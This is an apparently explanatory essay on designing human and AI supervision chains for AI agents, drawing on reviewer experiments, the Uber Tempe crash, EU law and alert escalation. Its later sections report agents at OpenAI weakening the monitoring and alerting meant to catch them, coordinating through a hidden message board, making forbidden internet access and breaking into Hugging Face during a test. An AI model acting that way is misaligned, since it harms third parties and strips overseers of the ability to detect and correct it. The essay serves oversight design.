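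Without blinding, second reviewers spent significantly less time than first reviewers and raised far fewer false alarms. But they did not do significantly worse than people working alone, so this wasn't clear evidence of loafing. First reviewers may have tried harder because a colleague would see their marks, although the extra time they spent compared with people working alone just missed statistical significance. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the pairs did about as well as in the blinded experiment.

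The gain from a second reviewer was large in both versions, but the pairs also spent about twice as long on each image. Cymek did not test one person with double the time, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time rather than the second reviewer. A manager deciding between hiring a second reviewer and giving the current one half as many cases would need that comparison.

Other work suggests that nonblinded review is riskier. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. According to Cymek, second checkers who saw a reliable colleague's verdicts checked much less than people working alone, while those in a blinded version did not. Pairs still caught more defects than individuals in both versions. An on-call responder with several alerts open is probably more like these participants than like someone who only has to look for letters.

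The first checker's reliability also matters. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people looking for errors in documents. According to Cymek's review, the second person spent less time and missed more when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. In a material inspection test, the first inspector found only 66% of the defects, and second inspectors who had heard that this colleague was highly experienced did no worse than those who had not. Seeing a colleague's mistakes seems to keep people alert. This is a problem for AI supervision, because the people checking the monitors will see fewer mistakes as the monitors improve.

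*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students inspected images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot arm had appeared to inspect them and mark the defects. The robot's scripted marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the task, then missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five and people working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups spent about the same time and uncovered about the same area of each board. The researchers suspect that people who worked after the robot kept up the motions of searching but paid less attention, which they call looking but not seeing. The result is somewhat fragile, because the reported test statistic would miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. If it holds up, a log of a reviewer opening every file and spending several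 minutes on each would not be enough to establish that the reviewer had checked them.

Hospitals have much longer experience with second checks, but their results are mixed. Among the mammography studies that Cymek reviews, some found that a second radiologist detected slightly more cancers, another found no difference, and in one, false alarms outweighed the extra detections. A Dutch study found that blinded double reading detected marginally more cancers than nonblinded reading but also produced slightly more false alarms. For double-checking medicines, Cymek cites interview studies that describe staff feeling less responsible, skipping the second check when they are short of time, or deferring to a senior colleague. Interviews can't establish how many wrong doses these checks catch.

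### Sagan's argument against adding guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that additional guards can make a nuclear site less secure. He gave three reasons:

- *Common failures.* Safeguards that seem separate can fail together, and an added guard may even cause the failure by helping thieves from the inside. Aviation has a well-known technical example. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the debris disabled all three of its hydraulic systems, which were there to back each other up.
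- *Shirking.* Guards do less because they count on each other.
- *Overcompensation.* People who feel safer take more risks.

Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation in which Sagan assumed that each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Two or three people then do better than one, but a larger group eventually does worse. For example, say a lone guard stops 90% of intruders and each added guard lowers every guard's rate by 15 percentage points. If their failures are independent, two or three guards together stop about 94%, four stop 91%, and five stop 83%. The starting rate is invented, and no experiment described here had more than two people checking the same thing, so three is not a proven limit. The calculation is still a reason to test whether a third reviewer helps before relying on that reviewer.

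Of Sagan's three mechanisms, the experiments support shirking most clearly, mainly when people have several tasks and nobody evaluates them individually. The evidence on common failures is less direct. Cymek's blinded reviewers made nearly independent mistakes, but the crews that shared an automated system were no better protected against its errors than individuals were. None of the experiments tested overcompensation, because participants could not choose how much risk to take. An AI developer can choose to take more risk, for example by giving agents wider permissions once a second person reviews their work. This could allow more extra harmful actions than the second reviewer catches.

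### People supervising AI agents

The experiments used simple material and lasted from under an hour to about an hour and a half. People who supervise AI agents read far more, for far longer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

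Mitchell and colleagues add a longer-term concern, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. This decline may also affect the AI systems, because if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents learn from careless approvals too.

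This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, some of it on chatbots or older automation and some of it self-reports from programmers. It contains no experiment and does not compare one reviewer with two. Still, the shortcuts it describes are a reason to doubt that two reviewers of agents would be as independent as Cymek's letter-searchers. If both trust the agent's plan, both will approve a session in which the agent departed from it. Hiding their verdicts from each other does not prevent this, so at least one of them needs to look at what the agent did.

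### Setting up a second review

The gains in these experiments come from counting a problem as found if *either* person finds it. Organisations often use a second person to confirm an alert before anyone acts. If two independent reviewers each recognise 80% of real cases, they catch 96% when either can trigger a response but only 64% when both must agree. Requiring agreement makes sense where acting wrongly is more dangerous than failing to act, as with the EU AI Act's two-person rule for certain biometric identifications, but when the task is to stop a dangerous agent, it makes a miss more likely.

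*Hiding the first verdict* is easy and probably worthwhile for busy reviewers. It made little difference to pairs' performance in Cymek's 2024 experiments, but it protected against loafing in the 2022 study, where people had other tasks. However, a blinded reviewer can't save time by concentrating on what the first one marked. In an AI chain, hiding the colleague's decision also isn't enough if the monitor's explanation is at the top of the page. Reviewers could record their own judgement from the transcript and logs before opening that explanation. They could also receive a mix of cases that a colleague dismissed and cases that a colleague wanted to escalate, so that they can't infer the first verdict from receiving the case.

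*Making each reviewer's work identifiable* has the best experimental support, since the expectation of individual feedback was enough to restore the benefit of a second person in Cymek's 2018 experiments. Each reviewer would enter a verdict under their own name and later learn whether it was right. Nobody knows the right answer for certain in most real cases, so this works best with planted test cases. The feedback should be about what reviewers found, not time spent, which is easy to measure but would not have revealed the problem in the robot experiment. Managers should also watch for a rise in false alarms. First reviewers in the nonblinded experiment, who knew a colleague would see their marks, raised 3.8 on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

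The third option is to split the task. Two reviewers can each take half of the alerts and spend twice as long on each, or one can read the transcript while the other reads the network logs. Research on loafing suggests that people hold back less when their contribution doesn't duplicate someone else's. Each person's responsibility and workload are also clearer. But neither reviewer has a backup, and loafing can return in another form if each assumes that the other half of the work would have revealed any serious problem.

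For most chains, a reasonable default is probably to assign each alert to one named person and keep second reviews for dismissals that would be dangerous if wrong, since those cases would otherwise drop out of the chain. If the queue is already long, having a second person read every case would lengthen delays like the one METR found at Anthropic. Large or scattered teams need particular care. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a brainstorming study of 140 people in 32 teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain how team size and distance affected loafing.

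### Signs that reviewers have stopped checking

Asking the reviewers is unlikely to settle the matter. In the robot experiment, people in both groups reported working hard and feeling responsible. These signs are more informative, though most of them can also have an innocent explanation:

- The second reviewer almost never disagrees with the first, even though audits show that the first makes mistakes.
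- Disagreements become much more common when the first verdict is hidden.
- Reviewers can't say what evidence they relied on. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people had opened the very information that revealed an error and afterwards had no idea what it was.
- Written justifications repeat the monitor's explanation, or cite the agent's plan or a passed test without mentioning anything the agent did.
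- Approvals get faster during a shift and objections get rarer, while the mix of cases stays the same. Speed alone may only reflect practice, since people in the experiments also got faster when they worked alone.
- Several people have opened an alert and nobody has recorded a decision.

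## Deciding who is responsible at each layer

When a harmful session gets through a supervision chain, almost everyone involved can name someone else who should have stopped it. For example, the responder dismissed the case because the AI investigator had rated it low risk, the engineer in charge of the investigator expected a person to review it properly, and the head of safety never received it. These accounts can all be true, which leaves nobody with much reason to repair the layer that failed. Such *blame passing* can also end with everyone blaming the same person, usually the last one to handle the case, who may have had little chance of getting it right. A designer has to prevent both outcomes, preferably before an incident gives anyone a stake in who is held responsible.

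### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge officials individually. Roughly, officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them. Several people can meet that test at once, and finding one of them responsible doesn't reduce the others' responsibility. Thompson rejected two common alternatives. He objected to holding the person at the top responsible because that person may have known nothing about the matter, and to holding the whole organisation responsible because that treats an official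 who objected the same as one who went along.

People near the top of an AI supervision chain have an unusually strong excuse for not knowing about a failure, because they know mainly what reaches them from the lower layers. The excuse is weaker if they could have arranged to know more. A head of safety can't know about each session that a monitor misses, but can ask for the monitor's miss rate and find out whether anyone has measured it.

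### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operators of automated systems often absorb blame in a similar way, except that they protect the technology. The nearest human takes responsibility for a system they had little control over.

One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the later discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish did not deny these mistakes, but she argued that the design of the automation had helped produce them.

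On-call responders are in a similar position. They join a case late, know it mostly through a monitor's summary, and their names appear first in the log. But blaming an operator is sometimes fair, depending on how much the operator could have seen and done.

### How delegation changes blame

Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) tested whether people can escape punishment by leaving an unfair choice to someone else. In groups of four, the first participant could either give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give 9 to a second participant and leave the other two with 1 each. The first participant could also hand the choice to the second, who had the same two options. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to reduce the other participants' points.

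Most of the punishment for the unfair choice fell on the participant who made it. When the second participant made it after a delegation, the first escaped most of the punishment but still collected the 9 points. Participants also delegated more often when the receivers could punish, so avoiding blame seems to have been one of their reasons for delegating.

In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the best predictor of punishment was how much each person's choice had raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose a manager passes a decision about a risky agent to an employee who approves 95% of such requests. Delegating raises the probability of approval to 95%, and the employee's choice adds only the last 5 percentage points. By this measure, delegating reduces the manager's responsibility only to the extent that the employee might have refused. The experiment was a one-off game for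 small sums, which differs greatly from a company's investigation of an incident, but the result is still a good reason to record who delegated a decision as well as who made it.

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when they act within a hierarchy. Participants could press a key to give another person a painful shock or take money from them, in return for a small gain. Each key press also produced a tone, and participants estimated the delay between the two. People tend to perceive this delay as shorter when they act voluntarily. Participants who followed the experimenter's orders perceived it as longer than those who chose freely, which the researchers took as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something.

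*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) added people who only passed on someone else's order. Their sense of agency did not differ from that of the commanders. In brain scans, regions associated with empathy responded less in both roles than in people who delivered the shock themselves. This suggests that distance from the act matters at least as much as rank. If the responder who forwarded a case does not feel fully responsible for it, the head of safety may not either. However, time estimates are an indirect measure of agency, and these experiments did not test whether people with a weaker sense of agency check cases less carefully.

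### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined every layer of supervision above the car. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most complete public accounts of how a supervision chain failed. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault or legal liability.

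*The software.* The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as vehicle and bicycle, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent, then suppressed braking for one second. This was meant to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

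*The operator* sat alone behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, in breach of Uber's rules, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

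Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators, a driver and a second person who noted unusual events on a laptop. After Uber installed a tablet that made this easier, it gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars. Safety had not been the second operator's main task, but the NTSB thought that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. The experiments on paired reviewers give some reason to doubt that a second person would have helped to spot hazards. The benefit of reminding the driver is more convincing, because a colleague in the next seat would have seen her phone.

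A camera in each Uber test car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Nine lost their jobs and nine received more training. Uber therefore knew that operators used their phones and could have found out how often. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job too, so one person was responsible for both running the tests and judging their risks.

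*The state.* Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if a person sat in the car, and Uber submitted nothing. The NTSB listed the state transport department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. The governor suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but when the NTSB finished its report 20 months later, other companies could still test cars in Arizona the same way.

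Nearly all the safeguards in this chain depended on the operator's attention. The state accepted a person in the car as sufficient, the managers counted on that person to follow the rules, and the software gave her an extra second to act. The NTSB noted that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer.

### Who answered for it

The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to another county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The operator's case took more than five years. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, *Arizona State Law Journal*). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence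 of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023).

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin treats this as a clear example of the moral crumple zone. He calls the operator a "liability sponge" and explains her distraction as the normal result of giving someone a long, passive monitoring task. His explanation is only partly convincing, because she had more control than Elish's pilots and watching a show is more of a choice than letting attention drift. The NTSB described her behaviour both as a typical effect of complacency and as deliberate.

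But the operator's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's. Uber's managers decided how many people sat in the car, whether anyone watched the footage and when automatic braking was active. The operator decided none of this, yet only she received a criminal sentence. The prosecutors may still have been right about Uber, since criminal liability requires different evidence from an accident investigation. Even so, a company can't rely on courts to hold the people who made the important decisions responsible, so it has to assign responsibility internally.

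### What European law adds

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which a German bank had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and tried to pass responsibility to its business partners, arguing that it merely supplied scores while they made the decisions.

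The court disagreed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

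The same reasoning can help in judging layers of AI supervision. If employees suspend customers' accounts almost every time a monitor gives a high risk score, the score is effectively the decision, even if a person signs off on it. Whether Article 22 applies to a particular suspension depends on how seriously the suspension affects the customer. The ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong or establish who must pay for damage. A company can still measure how often reviewers depart from the monitor's recommendation, and should be suspicious if they never do.

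The EU's AI Act addresses responsibility more directly, through two articles on systems that it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring or education:

- Article 14 applies mainly to the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
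- Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to believe that the system presents a serious risk.

Article 14(5) adds the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a surveillance camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate. The text does not explicitly require that the second person be unaware of the first one's verdict, so the second person could still loaf, as researchers found in some nonblinded reviews.

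None of these duties applies yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. The earlier date covers systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including biometric identification, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Even then, many supervision chains will remain outside both articles, because AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. A developer that monitors its own coding agents may therefore have no duty under Article 26 to name anyone.

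Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's division of roles suits agents. One company may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may use it, and each lacks information that the others have. The Act relies on providers to pass information along, but Gardhouse and colleagues think this does not solve the problem of many hands.

### Long chains of AI agents

Even more parties are involved when agents delegate to each other, since one agent might give part of its task to a second, which gives part of that to a third. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a task involves handing over authority and responsibility as well as work. It warns that an agent tends to carry out any request that doesn't violate its instructions or trigger its safety training. Each agent can then act as an "unthinking router" that passes a small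 misunderstanding down the chain.

Their remedy is to add friction. An agent that receives an ambiguous request should question it or ask a person, even if the request looks safe. They also call for stricter "liability firebreaks", points past which responsibility can't simply be handed on, before irreversible actions such as deleting a database. Drafting an email would need less protection than sending it. This framework is untested, and asking people more questions could worsen the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Limiting the questions to irreversible steps would help reduce that fatigue.

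*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes binding each agent to a human owner before it acts. In its example, Alice gives her agent a digital credential that lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) includes a method for attributing shares of an error to the agents in a delegation chain. This could help engineers find the agent that needs fixing, but a person still has to answer for each agent's share, because an agent can't compensate a victim or answer to a board.

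Naming that person can create another crumple zone. Alice may be unable to see what her agent's sub-agents are doing, even though her name is on the credential. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act take too simple a view of human involvement, which can turn the human into a scapegoat. The paper distinguishes between someone who can only let a process continue or stop it, someone who makes a single choice at the end, and someone who works with the system throughout. More involvement makes the process easier to understand, but makes responsibility harder to assign to either the human or the machine. Of the five kinds of failure the paper lists, only one is a failure of the human. The others concern the machine, the workflow, the interface between human and machine, and outside pressures.

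Htin proposes giving the companies involved separate legal duties. Deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do, developers would have to demonstrate that their systems are robust, and both would have to monitor and report failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management process. This would reduce the pressure on the operator, but a documented process can do little to prevent real failures if it is not followed, as when Uber hardly enforced its written policy on drug testing.

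The scapegoat objection is strong against naming one person for a whole chain, but much weaker against naming one person for each decision, as long as that person can actually make that decision. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, proposed by Sterz and others in 2024: the overseer understands the system, has the power to intervene, has enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and shares the aims of the oversight. Having enough time should be a fifth condition. If any of these is missing, whoever was supposed to provide it should answer for that.

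### A responsibility table for the invented company

The made-up chain from the beginning misses about 4.2 of the 10 harmful sessions a day. The AI reviewer misses 1.0 of them, the AI investigator 0.9, the on-call responder 1.6 and the head of safety about 0.6. Responders miss more than any other layer, but these figures alone don't justify blaming them. Nearly half of the missed sessions are lost before any person sees them, and responders have little time. They receive about 108 cases a day. With one responder on each of three eight-hour shifts, that is 36 cases per shift and about 13 minutes for each, without breaks.

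The table makes someone responsible for each layer and for people's working conditions. A real table would also name the person in each role and a deputy. The limit of 40 cases is invented.

| Layer or decision | Who answers for it | What they answer for | What they need | What they don't answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' permissions | Head of the agent team | Giving agents only the access they need, and running none without a monitor | Confirmation that monitoring is on | Errors by a monitor that was running |
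| AI reviewer | Head of monitoring | Whether it reads all traffic, and how much it misses | Test cases, a sample of unflagged sessions, power to block unmonitored work | Cases it flagged that others dismissed |
| AI investigator | Head of investigations | Cases it wrongly closes, and the false alarms it passes on | Original transcripts and logs, power to change its settings | Sessions the reviewer never flagged |
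| Each alert | Responder named on the rota | Stopping the session, escalating it, or dismissing it with a written reason | Transcript and logs, power to stop a session alone, at most 40 cases per shift | Cases they never received, or could not reach because of the limit |
| Responders' workload | Head of operations | Enough trained people on every shift | Budget, daily case counts | A careless decision by a responder with enough time |
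| Escalated cases | Head of safety | A decision on every case accepted | Power to stop the whole system, a deputy | Cases nobody escalated, unless a known fault in the chain explains why |
| The chain as a whole | Chief executive | Anything the other rows leave out, and resources that managers asked for and did not get | Regular test results, reports on unowned problems | Individual errors in a chain with adequate resources |

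The table needs three rules to prevent gaps in responsibility between its rows. The person who sends a case remains responsible for it until the next person accepts it. A manager who delegates a task is still responsible for the choice of person and the conditions of the work. Two people can each be fully responsible for the same failure. None of the studies above tested such a table, and the best evidence for it is indirect. People in Cymek's experiments checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance.

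Suppose a responder dismisses a real alert near the end of a shift. If the log shows 30 cases and a complete transcript, the responder has to explain the dismissal. If it shows 60 cases, which is 20 above the limit, the responder still has to explain the dismissal, but the head of operations also has to explain why one person had so many cases. If the head of operations had asked for another responder and the chief executive had refused, the chief executive has to explain the refusal.

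## Passing alerts upward

The invented company misses harmful sessions when a monitor or a person misjudges a case. Real chains can miss more, because an alert may also stop between layers when someone sees the problem but tells nobody who can act. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff twice noticed agents behaving in ways that later contributed to it, but the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know about these observations.

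### Good layers, poor chain

If an alert has to get through every layer, the share of harmful sessions that the company acts on is the product of the layers' success rates:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the share of harmful sessions reaching a layer that the layer passes on or, at the top, acts on. Multiplying these shares shows that the invented company acts on 5.8 of its 10 harmful sessions a day. With every layer at 90%, a company would act on 66% of harmful sessions if it had four layers and 48% if it had seven.

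The formula also helps a designer decide which layer to improve. Halving the responder's miss rate from 20% to 10% raises the company's result from 5.8 to 6.6 sessions a day, while halving the AI reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 5% raises it only to 6.2.

The rates above assume that each layer receives and reads whatever the previous one sends, so they should also be multiplied by the success rate of each hand-off. In practice, a page may go to someone who has left the team, or the head of safety may read the first line of a message and take it for a routine update. If the page to the responder and the message to the head of safety each get through 95% of the time, the company acts on 5.3 sessions instead of 5.8. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this loss, because both senders did their jobs.

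Some cases may not need to go all the way up. If the responder can stop a session without asking the head of safety, the company stops 6.5 harmful sessions a day, but it also stops about five harmless ones by mistake because nobody checks the responder's decision first. That seems worthwhile for a coding session that someone can restart an hour later. Mistaken stops are harder to accept for a large training run, although even there a short pause is much less disruptive than a cancellation.

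### How many alerts a responder can handle

The responders receive 108 alerts a day, about eight of them real. With one responder on duty at all times, they have 24 hours a day to handle them. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take 18 hours, but real incidents take longer than false alarms. If each of the eight real alerts takes an hour and the false ones still take ten minutes, the total is nearly 25 hours a day, and the queue grows.

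The company can change the load by moving the investigator's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it alerts a person. With a stricter threshold, the investigator might pass on 80% of harmful sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 2% at present. With a looser one, it might pass on 95% and 5%. The last two columns give the number of harmful sessions the company acts on each day.

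| Threshold | Real alerts per day | False alarms per day | Work at ten minutes each | Acted on, if responders still recognise 80% | Acted on, if the workload changes their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 7.2 | 25 | 5 hours | 5.2 | 5.8 (at 90%) |
| Present | 8.1 | 100 | 18 hours | 5.8 | – |
| Looser | 8.6 | 250 | 43 hours | 6.2 | 5.4 (at 70%) |

Loosening the threshold helps if the company also hires enough responders. If it keeps one per shift, each alert gets less than six minutes, and the change does harm if responders recognise fewer than about 76% of real cases. With the stricter threshold, each alert could get about 45 minutes. If the extra time raised the responders' accuracy to 90%, the company would do as well as it does now with less than a third as many alerts. These accuracy figures are guesses, but a real company could measure them by planting test cases on busy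 and quiet days.

Better-behaved agents would not reduce the responders' load much. If only one session a day were harmful instead of ten, they would still get about 100 false alarms a day and an average of 0.8 real alerts. Someone working one shift a day would see a real alert about every fourth shift. The NTSB warned after the Tempe crash that people become worse at monitoring as failures become rarer, and this would then apply to the responders too.

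### Severity levels

A company can also keep the threshold where it is and sort the alerts by severity. An alert's *severity level* is a grade that determines who is told and how fast. Suppose the investigator grades 20 of the 108 alerts as serious, including six of the eight real ones. Paging a responder for those 20 and leaving the other 88 for working hours makes the night shift much easier, but the other two real cases wait until morning.

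An alert's grade therefore matters as much as the detection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes two cases from October 2026 in which AI agents inside OpenAI weakened the monitoring or alerting meant to catch misbehaviour. Neither case was graded P0, the only grade that pages the company's Security team immediately.

A scheme that grades alerts by the damage done so far will tend to give a low grade to alerts about disabled monitoring, because switching off an alarm does no damage by itself. But it makes everything that happens afterwards less likely to be detected. Alerts about the monitoring itself should be graded by what could go undetected as a result.

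### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills. For weeks beforehand, agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other notes on an improvised message board. The table shows how the warnings moved through the company, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

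| Date | Who knew | What they decided | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, which were using the board | The test did not need to stop | Not stated |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders found a serious compromise of an internal service, but the leaders in charge did not know about the board | To take the service offline and repair it; testing resumed on 7 July | The maker of the service's software |
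| 19–20 July | Responders traced a new alert to a hacking test, and the next day linked it to Hugging Face | To stop the test | Hugging Face and, regularly from then on, OpenAI's executives |

The monitoring tool and the investigation both worked on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the board to move through the network. The failure came afterwards, when the test was allowed to continue and the finding did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Eight days later, those leaders were dealing with the next alarm without knowing that the board existed, although at least two groups in the company could have told them.

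This probably affected the decision to resume testing. The leaders knew about a security flaw, and their teams had blocked it, so restarting on 7 July looked reasonable. If they had also known that agents in separate runs were working together, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would try again. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Stopping one test on 27 June might have achieved less than telling the leaders that the agents were working together, because other tests of the same model could have produced the same behaviour later.

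It is unclear who had the final say on 27 June. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests that somebody else could have overruled them. OpenAI does not name such a person in the passage or give a reason for the advice.

OpenAI's best explanation is that it sorted incidents into traditional security and safety categories, while agents' behaviour can take new forms that fit neither. Recognising these forms may take specialists from several teams. If agents were exchanging notes, an alignment researcher might see an interesting finding, while a security engineer might see a test generating too much network traffic. Each could handle their part sensibly without anyone connecting the two observations.

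OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings were among the causes. The post also states that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", where the technical report has only "could have". "Should" fits the facts better, since forbidden internet access clearly breaks a test's rules, whatever the agent's reasons.

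OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its own agents were responsible. The alert that led to that discovery came on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended.

Most public information about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood published a long independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June and the response of 5 and 6 July. OpenAI was still reviewing its own procedures when it published its account.

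Faster alerts would not necessarily have helped. When OpenAI's monitors caught a model's unauthorised internet access in September, the team could investigate while the training run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is an improvement on July. But people also investigated the 27 June alert during the test, and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI's replay of the July incident measures when the monitors raise an alert, but it cannot predict what a responder will do with it.

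### A warning that reached management

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the warning went further up, to management, which decided not to alert the police. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot. An automated system flagged the messages to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to contact the Canadian police. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. A spokesperson said the activity did not meet OpenAI's threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company blocked the account.

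In February 2026 the user, by then 18, allegedly killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a news item on a Maryland government website. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for failing to report the account.

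Several groups of victims and relatives have sued OpenAI. Their complaints go further than the newspaper's account, alleging that an internal safety team recommended sending the chats to the police and that leaders vetoed this. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also allege the user opened a new account. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI denies that the executive the suits blame took part in the original decision. In the statements the article quotes, the company neither confirms nor denies that a team recommended a referral to the police.

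The government of British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, claiming that a single phone call could have prevented the shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that provincial officials asked to see the chats and that OpenAI refused. Without the chats, outsiders can't judge whether management applied its threshold correctly.

They can judge the threshold itself. It requires the risk to be both credible and imminent, so a believable plan for an attack months away doesn't meet it. About eight months passed between the flag and the shooting. If the only choices are to call the police or to block the account, such a case ends with the block and nobody is assigned to review it again. A third option would have been to keep the case open under a named employee, who would check for new accounts and reconsider the decision if anything changed.

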